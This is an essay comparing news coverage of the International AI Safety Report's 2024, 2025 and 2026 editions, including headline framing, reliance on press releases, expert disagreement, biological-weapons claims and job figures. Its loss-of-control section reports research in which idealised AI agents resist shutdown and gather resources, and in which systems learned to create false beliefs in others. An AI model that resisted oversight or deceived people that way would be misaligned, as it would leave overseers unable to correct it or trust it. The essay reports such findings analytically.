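# How the press covered the International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026

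## The report, its editions and how they reach the press

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The British government commissioned it at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and about thirty countries nominate experts to advise on it. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award. Its three editions each came out shortly before an international AI summit: an interim report in May 2024 (Seoul), a first full report in January 2025 (Paris) and a second in February 2026 (New Delhi). The longest edition is 298 pages, so most people who have heard of the report probably know it from the news.

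### The mandate from Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the project on 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit. He told delegates that every country had committed to nominate experts, and he named the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, as the inspiration (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a short statement of the same day, sets out the terms. Bengio would chair a group of academics, and Britain would supply the secretariat. The group would summarise existing research on the most capable models, do no new research, and make no recommendations on policy or regulation.

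The list attached to that statement has 29 countries and the European Union. The government's later pages put the number of nations at Bletchley at 30, which matches the list only if the EU counts as one. The 30 countries with an expert on the report's panel in 2024 are the same 29 plus New Zealand.

Three months later, the UK government's rules for the project, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), repeated the ban on recommendations by committing the report to neutrality on policy. Neither document includes a reason, but a likely one is that China, the United States, the EU and Saudi Arabia regulate AI in very different ways. Their nominees can work on a shared account of the evidence but could hardly agree on what the law should be. A reporter who wants to end an article with what governments should do therefore has to ask a person, usually Bengio or a minister.

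### Who writes it, and what the panel does

Bengio has more power over the text than the phrase "30 countries" suggests. Under the 2024 rules, he appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and he has the final decision on scope, content and wording. The Expert Advisory Panel, with one nominee from each participating government or international body, advises him, meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat seek consensus among the panel's members. If they cannot reach it, he decides, and a member who still objects can have the objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The writers must also state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree.

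According to the front matter of the newest edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the panel "provided technical feedback only". It endorses no policy. Publicity for the report tends to confuse the panel with the full list of contributors. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* (January 2025) said that 30 countries and three international bodies had nominated all 100 experts. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, made the same mistake but put the number at 96. In the list of contributors, 33 of the 96 are panel members. The other 62, leaving out Bengio, are writers and advisers he was responsible for appointing. A headline announcing that thirty governments have warned of something would therefore be wrong, even if their nominees read the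 drafts.

Panel members also have the task of sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries, so a member who is quoted praising the report in a national newspaper is doing part of the job. This task is set out in the July 2025 membership list, the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report*.

Bengio's own remarks need similar care. According to the disclaimers in the 2024 and 2025 editions, the report does not represent the views of its chair. The 2026 edition softens this to "not necessarily". He speaks for himself in interviews, and what he says may not be in the report.

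### The editions and their figures

The "State of the Science" report became the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety in February 2024, according to the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. The interim edition had a slightly different title, and the first full report introduced the present name. Because of these changes, articles from 2024 are easy to miss.

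The contributor and country figures in the table come from the editions themselves: *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) and the 2026 edition (Bengio and colleagues, 2026). The page counts are for the whole file, including covers and references.

| Published | Official name | Pages | Contributors | Countries and bodies with a panel nominee | Summit that followed |
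|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI: Interim Report | 132 | 75 | 30 countries, EU, UN | AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 |
| 29 January 2025 | International AI Safety Report | 298 | 96 | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 |
| 3 February 2026 | International AI Safety Report 2026 | 220 | over 100 | 29 countries, EU, OECD, UN | India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 |

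Outlets give both 96 and 100 experts for the 2025 edition. The figure in the report is 96, and a count of the names in it gives 96 as well, with Bengio included. The round number is the government's. It stands in the press release and again on the publication page, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, so an article with "100 experts" has most likely followed one of these. Nothing much hangs on four people, but the number is a handy sign of whether a reporter opened the report. (The interim edition's 75 only fits its own list of names if one leaves Bengio out.)

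The 2026 figures are easier to misread. The report repeatedly refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that exceeds 30 only if the organisations are counted. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in their online summary *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list 29 nations plus the UN, the OECD and the EU; the United States is the country that dropped out. BISI, a British think tank, changed this to more than 30 countries plus those three bodies in its *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). BISI also credited over 100 experts with writing the report, but the writing team had a little over 30 members, and the larger number includes everyone who advised.

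Two short supplements came out between the full editions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) appeared in October 2025 and covered capabilities and their implications for risk. Their second Key Update (2025) appeared that November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. No summit came directly after either update.

### Three questions and three classes of risk

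All the editions cover what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how people can reduce those risks.

On the last of these, the 2025 edition covers mostly engineering, such as ways of training more trustworthy models and monitoring them in use. Researchers in system safety, the study of accidents in whole systems of people and machines, criticized this focus. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that technical measures leave out the context in which people use a system, and that a reliable system is not necessarily safe. The 2026 edition has a broader chapter, with sections on institutions and societal resilience.

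The 2025 edition sorts risks into three classes. Malicious use covers intended harm, such as a criminal using AI to break into computer networks. Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intends, as when a biased system treats one group of people worse than another. Systemic risks come from the wide adoption of AI across a society, and include job losses from automation. The three classes contain thirteen headings, from fake content to copyright. Loss of control, the scenario in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it, is listed under malfunctions with reliability and bias. It takes up about ten of the roughly 95 pages on risk, so a headline about loss of control alone leaves out most of the risks in the report.

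The 2026 edition keeps the same classes but drops some of their contents. Bengio's team narrowed it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and removed bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright as subjects. That energy use did not appear in headlines in February 2026 is therefore not evidence that editors had lost interest in it.

### From press release to trade press

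The UK government issued the press releases that launched the first two editions, and the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report issued the 2026 release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The launch texts give reporters very different material. For the interim edition, the government listed nine takeaways on its publication page, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and three of them are about matters on which experts disagree. The January 2025 release names no specific danger. It is mostly about the report's standing and calls it a "global handbook on AI safety". Reporters who wanted a headline about cyberattacks or bioweapons had to consult the report or ask someone. The 2026 release lists six highlights, including deepfakes, biological misuse and cyberattacks, and doesn't mention disagreement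 among experts.

A release can also make a stronger claim than the report itself. According to the 2026 highlights, AI systems can now complete some programming tasks that would take a person several hours. The report's own list of key developments says that AI agents reliably complete tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. Both may be right, since "reliably" sets a higher bar, but a reporter working from the release alone would print the larger figure.

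Some outlets interview Bengio before publication day, so they have remarks that are not in the press release and an article ready that morning. News agencies such as the Associated Press write their own articles, which many other outlets reprint. Takeaway lists go through the report topic by topic, with a paragraph on each. They cover more topics than a news story can, but tend to give a well-documented harm and a disputed scenario equal weight.

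The technology trade press often follows over the next few days. It has more space but also relies on the press release. Computer Weekly's article on the interim edition used the same quote from Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, as the UK government's press release of May 2024. In 2025, TechRepublic's *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* quoted Bengio and said, more openly than most, that the quote came from a press release, though its headline attributes the report to Britain alone. The article also spent several sentences on o3, an OpenAI model that was announced after writing ended on 5 December 2024 and that the report covers only in a late note by Bengio. The German site heise online based the headline of its *AI Safety Report 2026* on a judgment that existing safety practices are insufficient.

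Press releases sometimes reach readers without a journalist's involvement. The Australian news agency AAP hosts the 2026 release on its website, with a notice that AAP had no part in creating it. This copy is a corrected version from 5 February, two days after the launch. It adds a final quotation from Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for information technology in India, the host of the coming summit. The quotation repeats most of his foreword to the report. Reporters who wrote on launch day apparently had a version without his quotation.

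### What to look for in an article

Articles can be compared on four points. One is the frame, the subject that the headline and opening paragraphs put first. The report covered thirteen kinds of risk in 2025, so the outlet, or whoever wrote the text it worked from, chose which to put first.

Articles can also differ in how they treat expert disagreement. The contributors to the 2024 and 2025 editions wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and an article can report that in its second paragraph, in its last or not at all. The wording also matters. Readers of "some experts warn" don't learn what the other experts think, but they would learn something about the state of the research from a sentence that gives both positions and the reason they differ.

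The report is meant to inform governments that are about to meet at a summit, and many articles mention the meeting. Mentioning that the report will be presented in Paris is different from reporting on what the governments there intend to do about it.

Finally, quotes beyond those from the chair and ministers are evidence that the reporter sought an outside view if they come from a critic or an independent researcher. The report's panel members, writers and senior advisers do not count as outsiders. The report had 96 contributors in 2025, many of them prominent, so a well-known person quoted in an article may well be one of them.

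The articles examined here came from searches and are not a representative sample. They probably underrepresent paywalled stories, broadcasts and coverage in languages other than English. The comparison can therefore show how particular outlets covered an edition, but not how common each kind of coverage was in the press worldwide.

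## The interim report of May 2024: disagreement as the headline

The interim report came out on Friday 17 May 2024, four days before the AI Seoul Summit opened, and several newsrooms led with how much its experts disagreed. Landi (2024) covered it for the Independent, a British news site, in *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says*, and Computer Weekly, a trade publication, ran *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. The Canadian Press, a news agency, sent out a story by Anja Karadeglija that ran under different headlines. Global News, a national broadcaster, used *Will AI help or harm us?*, followed by "Major international report says it’s unsure", while a local site in Ontario used *No expert consensus on AI risks, trajectory ‘remarkably uncertain’* (Karadeglija, 2024).

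Scientific reviews usually make headlines for what they establish, so it is odd that disagreement became the headline here. Outlets could have chosen a different one. The Logic, a Canadian business site, led with the speed of AI progress in *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks* (Hemmadi, 2024).

| Article | Subject of the opening | Where disagreement appears | Consensus that 2024 systems posed no loss-of-control risk | Link to the Seoul summit | People quoted |
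|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landi, the Independent | Possible benefits and harms | Headline, third paragraph | Absent | "Starting point for discussions" | Donelan |
| Computer Weekly | Disagreement | Headline, first sentence | Absent | In Donelan's quote | Bengio, Donelan, Schaake |
| Karadeglija, Canadian Press | Disagreement, and whether AI will help or harm | Headline, first sentence, last paragraphs | Second-last paragraph | Timing, and a line from the press release | Bengio, from his foreword |
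| Hemmadi, The Logic | Pace of progress | Middle, on one technical question | Absent | On the agenda | Nobody directly |

### What reporters took from the press release

None of the four articles quotes a critic or an independent researcher. The UK government's press release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, quotes 13 experts besides Bengio, all of whom had worked on the report as writers, senior advisers or panel members. Computer Weekly quoted one of them, Marietje Schaake, and introduced her as a policy director at Stanford University. The article doesn't mention that she was also one of Bengio's senior advisers, so her praise looks like an outside opinion.

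The release opens with the harm AI could do if governments and society "fail to deepen their collaboration on AI safety". That was the government's message ahead of a summit it was co-hosting. The report has no chapter on international cooperation, although Bengio's blog post *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* uses nearly the same phrase. The release mentions disagreement only in its fourth paragraph, after a "However".

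Landi and Computer Weekly both skipped the government's opening and went to that fourth paragraph, so they chose the frame themselves, but most of the wording came from the release. The release has "a lack of universal agreement among AI experts on a range of topics". Computer Weekly kept almost all of that, and Landi wrote that there is "not universal agreement among experts on a range of topics around AI". The phrase is weak because one dissenter is enough to rule out universal agreement, so a reader can't tell whether the experts were evenly split or nearly unanimous.

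At least one outlet did write about cooperation. *International cooperation needed to tackle uncertain future of AI, says expert report* (2024), in the Canadian trade publication The Wire Report, said that, according to the interim report, dealing with the risks requires "robust regulation". But the interim report's summary says that the report does not discuss policy interventions.

Landi's article is better than its dependence on the release suggests. It covers all three classes of risk, including details such as copyright and energy use, and notes that AI companies had not yet had major input. (Bengio had kept them out to avoid conflicts of interest.) It also has some slips typical of fast work. It places a paragraph from the release about the next edition inside Donelan's quote. It says that the experts nominated by governments compiled the report, but they advised a writing group of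 16. Landi also put "very good" and "very bad" outcomes in quotation marks where the report has "very positive" and "very negative".

Karadeglija evidently consulted the report itself. The phrase "remarkably uncertain" comes from its conclusion and is not in the press release, which she identified as the source of the government's claims. Of the four articles, only hers includes the experts' main point of agreement about loss of control.

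### What the experts disagreed about

Bengio and his contributors put their disagreements among the highlights of the executive summary, so a journalist who led with disagreement was reporting something they had chosen to emphasize.

Experts disagreed most broadly about the pace of progress. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. They were divided over scaling, which means training models with more computing power and data. AI companies were betting that further scaling, with refinements to existing methods, would keep producing better systems. If trends at the time continued, some models at the end of 2026 would use 40 to 100 times the computing power of the largest models published in 2023. Sceptics doubted that scaling would fix problems such as unreliability and factual errors without new research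 breakthroughs. Shortages of data, chips, money or electricity could also hinder scaling.

The experts also disagreed about existing systems, though on a narrower point than the press release's phrase "the state of current AI capabilities" implies. In the report, they disagreed over whether scaling had brought progress on fundamental problems such as causal reasoning. The report also warns generally that capabilities are hard to measure.

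The experts also disagreed about how likely the gravest risks were, among them mass unemployment, AI-enabled attacks and loss of control. According to the summary, these differences often come from different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well that will work and how fast the technology will advance. Two researchers could therefore agree on every technical fact and still give different odds, because one expects governments and companies to act in time and the other does not. All four articles reported that experts disagree, but none included this explanation.

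The interim report also found broad agreement that understanding of how these models work was very limited and that improving it should be a priority. Scams, fake sexual images and biased outputs were documented harms. The report found no strong evidence that the systems of 2024 posed a biological weapons risk, and no substantial evidence that they could automate sophisticated cyberattacks. The news coverage listed those two dangers among the things AI could do or that experts debate, but left out the report's judgment of the evidence.

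### Loss of control as a test of the headlines

"Experts disagree" can mean that there is too little evidence to settle a question, that experts expect different things to happen, or that they differ over what matters. The report's three-page passage on loss of control contains some of each kind of disagreement, so it is a good test of whether the headlines were fair.

Experts broadly agreed that the general-purpose AI of 2024 posed no significant risk of this kind because it was not capable enough. They disagreed about future AI agents, systems that plan and pursue goals with little human oversight.

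The evidence on such agents was thin and mixed. In some mathematical models, an idealised agent with enough planning ability will often resist human interference, gather resources and avoid being switched off, because this helps it reach whatever goal it has. But most of this work assumes that the goal is chosen at random, while developers have considerable influence over their systems' goals. Experiments under more realistic conditions gave the idea weak support. Researchers had also seen systems learn, without any prompting, to create false beliefs in others when this helped achieve a goal. But better training methods had made some of the newer and more capable systems easier to control than their predecessors. There was no agreed method for estimating a probability from this evidence.

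Forecasts also differed. Experts were unsure whether sufficiently capable agents would arrive in the medium term, and whether safety methods would be ready if they did. More laboratory work would settle only part of this uncertainty, because the rest depends on investment, competition and law.

Experts also differ over what matters, though this is easier to miss. The report sorts them into three groups: those who find the scenarios implausible, those who find them likely, and those who consider them improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. Someone in the third group may be quite close to a sceptic on the odds but disagree about how much effort a small chance of enormous harm warrants, which no experiment will settle. The report's conclusion takes a side, at least mildly, by citing the precautionary principle, the idea that serious possible harms call for action before there is proof,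 as a reason to put resources into understanding the risks.

The Computer Weekly headline is accurate when compared with this passage, but the article is less so. It needed one more sentence saying that experts agree today's AI cannot escape human control but are divided on whether future systems could. Instead, it describes disagreement over current capabilities in its first paragraph and over the likelihood of losing control in its third, so a reader could easily conclude that some experts thought ChatGPT might already be escaping human control. Landi's article has the same omission, and both probably got it from the press release.

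The Canadian Press story contains roughly that sentence, but only in its second half. Its weak point is the opening, which Global News turned into a headline, because the report did not try to answer whether AI will help or harm us. The report studied risks and stated that it was not assessing all of AI's effects on society, including its benefits. It also said that AI was already causing harm and could do a great deal of good if properly governed. "Unsure" fairly describes the writers' view of where the technology was heading, but as a verdict on AI as a whole, it wrongly implies that they had weighed the benefits against the harms.

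Although disagreement featured so heavily in the coverage, none of these articles mentioned the one formal dissent. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee on the panel, used his right to have an objection recorded. He found the tone excessively negative and worried that the language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also considered the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. His note, on page 86 after the conclusion, was the only disagreement in the document with a name attached, and a reporter who phoned him would have had a story that wasn't in the press release.

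### The Logic and the superalignment team

Hemmadi treated disagreement as a detail in a story about speed. He opened by calling the report the "world’s highest-stakes literature review" and summed it up as finding that AI was moving very fast in an unclear direction. He attributed the speed to each year's leading systems using about four times as much computing power and two and a half times as much data as the previous year's, and making better use of both. He then reported that experts were split on whether this scaling had brought AI any closer to being able to reason. Readers of The Logic therefore learnt more about the substance of the dispute than readers of the two British articles, although its headline did not mention disagreement.

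He also told readers that the report makes no explicit recommendations and deliberately concentrates on possible downsides. That context would have been useful under the Global News headline.

The article closes with a short item, headed "Meanwhile", reporting that OpenAI was dissolving its superalignment team, which was responsible for the safety of future AI models. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left earlier that week. The item gave readers a sense of what was happening inside a leading company, which a review of published research could not. The report's experts were divided on a closely related question, whether safety methods would be ready before much more capable systems were. Hemmadi does not link the item to that disagreement, and his list of risks never mentions loss of control, though he does say that AI could misbehave in ways nobody can yet predict.

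### From the launch to the Seoul summit

The report became less prominent in coverage as the summit approached. TechRadar's *Another major AI Safety Summit is on the table*, a preview of the meeting, covers the report in two background paragraphs. The article lists labour market disruption, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as potential risks, in the same order as the report's summary. It mentions uncertainty about AI's future pace but leaves out the end of the summary's sentence, which says that researchers debate how likely these scenarios are.

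On opening day, the Malaysian newspaper The Star printed an agency story, *World leaders must 'get serious' about AI and its risk, experts warn* (2024), that led with a paper in the journal *Science* rather than the interim report. In the paper, 25 prominent researchers argued that governments were moving too slowly and called for mandatory risk assessments with enforceable consequences. The story called it an "expert consensus paper", repeating the label in the University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). The article mentioned the interim report much further down, as a study that found its experts "uncertain". The Independent carried the same passage.

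One article therefore reported both consensus and doubt among experts without explaining how the two are compatible. The 25 signatories had chosen to back a call for action, whereas the report brought together nominees of 30 governments and could not make recommendations. People can also agree that governments should prepare for a danger and disagree about how likely it is. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist whom The Star quotes demanding strict regulation, was also a senior adviser on the interim report.

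The summit then produced plenty of news. Sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments. Ten countries and the EU agreed to work towards a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to identify thresholds at which the risks from AI would become severe.

Reporters who wanted to connect these agreements with the report could cite official wording, at least for the institutes. In the document behind the network, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the signatories affirmed that they meant to use "assessments such as the International AI Safety Report" to guide and align their policies. The link to the thresholds is looser. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), available in "The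 World and Japan" Database, notes the publication of the interim report in one paragraph and sets out the plan for thresholds in the next, without claiming that one led to the other. Governments had probably settled most of this wording before 17 May anyway.

The trade press covered the agreements in detail but left out the report. Computer Weekly, which had made the report's disagreements a headline only days before, ran two companion articles with the main title *AI Seoul Summit*. One describes the Statement of Intent but not the clause that names the report. The other quotes the ministerial statement at length but omits the paragraph about the report. Jackson's (2024) *AI Seoul Summit*, in TechRepublic, lists four takeaways, including the company commitments and the institutes, but does not mention the report.

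Analysts were more likely to mention the interim report, mostly as background. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists it among the results of the Bletchley Park summit but not among Seoul's achievements. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site, also mentions it as background and compares it to the UN climate panel.

Only one article, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Why AI Regulation is so Difficult*, links the report's findings to the summit's decisions. Frederic Spohr, who runs the German political foundation's Korea office, describes what the experts could not agree on and concludes that more research is essential. He writes that the states at Seoul "therefore agreed on further measures", beginning with the network of institutes. The "therefore" implies a closer link than the official text, in which the report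 is one example of the assessments that governments intended to use. Still, a reader of his article would understand why a summit might respond to scientific uncertainty by setting up research institutes. He introduces the company commitments with "in addition" and does not tie them to the report, and no other article in this group does so either. Google DeepMind (2024), whose parent company Google signed the commitments, had called the report's launch "an important component of the AI Seoul Summit" the day before the meeting.

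Loss of control returned to the news on the last day of the summit, through the ministers' statement. The ministers had written that severe risks could come from a model's potential ability to evade human oversight. *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at summit* (2024), a report on the close of the summit in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, lists "its ability to dodge human control" among AI's potential dangers in its first sentence. Dawn applies "potential" to the dangers rather than to the ability, so the sentence reads as if AI could already evade human control. Five days earlier, the interim report had recorded broad agreement that current AI lacked this ability.

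## The first full report of January 2025: a catalogue of dangers in the week of DeepSeek

The first full report came out on Wednesday 29 January 2025, when AI was already big news. Two days earlier, the app from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that claimed to need far fewer specialised chips than its rivals, had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store. The American chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value the same day, a record for any company, according to the Reuters Institute's *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI*. Bengio's writers had stopped work on 5 December, nearly eight weeks before the report appeared.

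Some outlets went through the report's list of dangers. Others led with DeepSeek's success or with o3, an unreleased OpenAI model. Both came too late for the report's main text.

### The Associated Press story

The Associated Press' *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks, experts say* opens with "extreme new risks" and gives widespread job losses, terrorism and AI "running amok" as examples. These match a sentence in Bengio's key findings that lists large-scale effects on the labour market, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and society losing control over AI. "Running amok" suggests a rampage, but people could also lose control gradually by handing over too many decisions. The agency also left out the next point in the key findings, that some experts think these risks are decades away while others think AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years.

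The agency also quotes the words "The stakes are high" and then immediately describes how much AI systems have improved. In the report, those words introduce the contributors' admission that they still disagree on questions "minor and major". The report discusses the improvement in AI systems three pages later.

The story covers disagreement among researchers well, but not until the eighth paragraph, after a mention of AI warnings that week from the Vatican and the group behind the Doomsday Clock. Bengio told the agency that researchers disagree about when AI will surpass people at a variety of tasks and about what will happen then. He called some scenarios "very beneficial" and others "terrifying", and said he wanted policymakers and the public to take stock of that uncertainty. Near the end, the story adds that the authors had not ranked the risks. That would have been useful next to the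 opening, which picks out three of them.

The agency cited its interview with Bengio as the source for the disagreement, although it could also have cited the report. Euronews then rewrote the story for its own site. *AI could pose new risks such as job losses* (2025) replaced "running amok" with society losing control, which is closer to the report. But it also removed Bengio, and because the disagreement had been attributed to him, it dropped his account of that too and kept only the dispute over jobs.

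The second paragraph of the agency's story describes the report as "backed by 30 countries including the U.S. and China", and calls this rare cooperation between rivals. China had nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the advisory panel, and the United States had nominated Saif M. Khan of its Department of Commerce. But according to its disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. Both countries also had nominees on the panel for the interim report. The agency doesn't mention this, and calls the January edition "first-of-its-kind".

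The American support also came from a government that had just left office, since writing ended more than six weeks before Donald Trump's inauguration. The agency reported that Trump had rescinded Joe Biden's AI safety policies on his first day but had not moved to disband the AI Safety Institute that Biden had set up. It also wrote that the report was meant to survive changes of government, but the United States had no nominee on the next edition's panel.

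In Australia, Information Age's *Experts warn of AI dangers in major new report* described the Chinese involvement more precisely, as an expert's contribution, but mentioned only one expert. The report lists at least three contributors who work in China: Zeng and two senior advisers from Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang.

### DeepSeek as a safety story

The Guardian published two pieces by Dan Milmo. His news story led on Bengio's warning, given in an interview, that DeepSeek's advances could raise safety risks. The report does mention DeepSeek's new model, R1, in a note Bengio added after the writing had finished, but as evidence that researchers were lowering the cost of models that do extra computing on each problem.

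Milmo's lead was still relevant to the report. The International AI Safety Report had warned in general terms that competitive pressure may lead companies to spend less time and money on managing risk, and Bengio was applying that warning to a new competitor. He knew the evidence well, and his inference was reasonable. But it was one man's view of events a few days old, and the report's other contributors had not reviewed it, so an article that opens with it needs to make clear that the claim is Bengio's.

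Bengio made the point again on 6 February, when he presented the report at the École normale supérieure in Paris. He said DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety", according to *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025), an AFP news agency story in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard.

Other outlets used DeepSeek to make different points. The Associated Press presented the company's success despite American export controls on advanced chips as a sign of the fierce rivalry between the United States and China, which had nonetheless cooperated on the report. Euronews mentioned only that DeepSeek had rattled the markets. None of this came from the UK government's press release, which mentions neither DeepSeek nor o3.

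The report was a review of existing research, so by design it contained little that was new, and its press release named no specific danger. DeepSeek gave reporters a reason to write about the report that week.

### What Bengio added about o3

In December, after the writing period had ended, OpenAI published early test results for o3, and Bengio added a two-page note about them before the key findings. o3 had done much better than any previous model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and it beat many, but not all, human experts on some of them. Bengio wrote that he was among the experts who, until recently, had thought one abstract reasoning test was out of reach.

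He concluded that progress might stay fast or accelerate. The results suggested that developers could overcome some earlier limitations through "inference scaling", or letting a trained model use more computing power on a problem. He therefore advised readers to keep in mind that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote their risk assessments. But there was no public information about how o3 performed on real work, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks. Footnotes in the key findings and the section on biological weapons direct readers to the note.

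This was the newest material in the document, and two specialist publications used it. *UK's International AI Safety Report Shows Progress is at Breakneck Speed* (Jackson, 2025), published by TechRepublic, mentions o3 in its first sentence. Jackson kept Bengio's warning that the test results reveal little about real-world tasks. But she wrote that the model "was assessed as part of" the report, when Bengio was passing on OpenAI's own early results and the report's experts had not tested it. She also wrote that these results "confirm" that more computing power improves performance, where Bengio had written that it "may help". For DeepSeek, she added a price comparison from the journal *Nature*, in which an experiment that cost over $370 with OpenAI's o1 would cost less than $10 with R1.

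Mark Lowey attributed the material better in *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents pursuing a goal* (Lowey, 2025), an article for the Canadian publication Research Money. He explained that o3 had appeared after the report was finished, that the results were OpenAI's and that the comments were Bengio's. But he left out the warning about real-world performance that Jackson had kept.

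Lowey also updated the report in a way that Bengio hadn't. Under the heading "Key findings of the report", he included a sentence on how Trump had already rolled back AI safety and environmental regulations, although the report was finished before Trump took office. Readers can't tell that this finding is Lowey's own, because most of the text around it is copied from the report without quotation marks.

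Information Age mentioned o3 by quoting Bronwyn Fox, Australia's nominee on the panel, who said that o3 and DeepSeek underscored "the high and even accelerating rate of advancement in AI capabilities". Her wording is very close to that of Bengio's note, except that he had written that the pace "may" remain high or accelerate.

| Article | Subject of the opening | Use of DeepSeek | Use of o3 | Disagreement among AI experts | Limits of AI help with weapons |
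|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | Job losses, terrorism, AI "running amok" | Rivalry between the US and China | None | Eighth paragraph, from an interview | Included, with a misapplied quote |
| Euronews | Job losses, terrorism, loss of control | Effect on markets | None | None | Same as the Associated Press |
| Jackson | o3 | Lower costs | First sentence | On the timing of risks | None |
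| Lowey | AI agents | None | Middle, from Bengio's note | On the timing of risks | None |

### Biological weapons: which qualification survived

The interim report had found no strong evidence that the AI systems of 2024 posed a biological weapons risk. The full report, published eight months later, included new evidence. In tests of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the model's plans for producing biological weapons were rated higher than plans by people with a relevant PhD 72% of the time. OpenAI raised its assessment of its models' biological risk from "low" to "medium".

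Bengio's team added several qualifications. OpenAI had not assessed whether its models were useful to novices. Making and using such a weapon still took expertise, materials and skilled physical work, so a novice with a good plan might well be unable to carry it out. Nobody had published a test of how well novices perform laboratory work with instructions from a language model. The team said that the credibility of the risk was a matter of substantial debate and that much of the evidence was classified.

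According to the summary that opens the section, new language models can generate step-by-step instructions for creating pathogens and toxins that surpass plans written by experts with a PhD, "though their practical utility for novices remains uncertain". Jackson quoted almost all of this accurately but left out the main qualification, stopping just before "though". Her readers learnt that AI can outdo the experts, but not that novices might get little practical use from the instructions.

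She also changed the purpose of some research. According to the executive summary, improved reasoning in AI systems can aid research on pathogens "or in other dual-use fields", which can serve medicine as well as weapons. In her version, the models can aid such research "with the aim of creating biological weapons".

The Associated Press included a qualification, but it took the words from a passage about something else. Its story says that AI models can provide step-by-step plans but that it is "unclear how well they capture the practical challenges" of turning the agents into weapons and delivering them. A reader will take "they" to mean the plans or the models, but in the report it refers to a set of tests. A recent language model had scored 100% on simulated mass production tasks and 80% on simulated delivery tasks, a rather alarming result that the AP left out. The details of the tests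 were not public, so it was unclear how realistic they were and how much the scores meant.

The misapplied quote still leaves readers with roughly the right idea. The story conveys the report's overall position, which is that AI makes the planning easier but its practical effect is unclear. The story's readers were better informed on this subject than Jackson's, although her quotation was more faithful. But the story didn't mention that the evidence had grown since May. Euronews kept the same passage, including the misapplied quote.

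Lowey reported the new evidence and the change from "low" to "medium", which he attributed to one major AI company "(not identified in the report)". The report's key findings leave out the name, but its section on biological and chemical attacks identifies the company as OpenAI, so Lowey probably worked from the opening pages. His list of malicious uses includes developing biological weapons but omits the summary's statement that real attempts still require substantial additional resources and expertise.

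### Jobs: what happened to the 60 per cent

The best-known number in the section on jobs comes from researchers at the International Monetary Fund, who estimated that today's general-purpose AI could affect 60% of current jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. The report cites the estimate only as "one study" with a reference number, so a reporter had to look up entry 640 in the bibliography to find the source.

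The figure is easy to misuse, because an affected job may be a better one. Bengio's team listed higher productivity, higher earnings, new tasks, lower wages and job losses among the likely effects. Early evidence was mixed. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, writers on one online labour market were earning 5.2% less a month. Customer service agents with an AI assistant were 14% more productive on average. Among firms that reported using AI, 27% had replaced some worker tasks with it, but only 5% reported any change in employment, and more than half of those changes were increases.

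None of the news agency or specialist coverage examined here, from the Associated Press, Euronews, Jackson and Lowey, included the 60% figure. The omission avoided a headline about 60% of jobs disappearing, but it also left readers with no indication of how many jobs might be affected when the Associated Press opened with "widespread job losses".

Further down, the agency's account is more balanced, and it covers the main positions on jobs in two or three lines, which is hard to do. It reports that AI is likely to transform a range of jobs and "displace workers". It adds that some researchers think there could be a net gain in jobs, that others think pay or employment will fall, and that there is "plenty of uncertainty" about the outcome.

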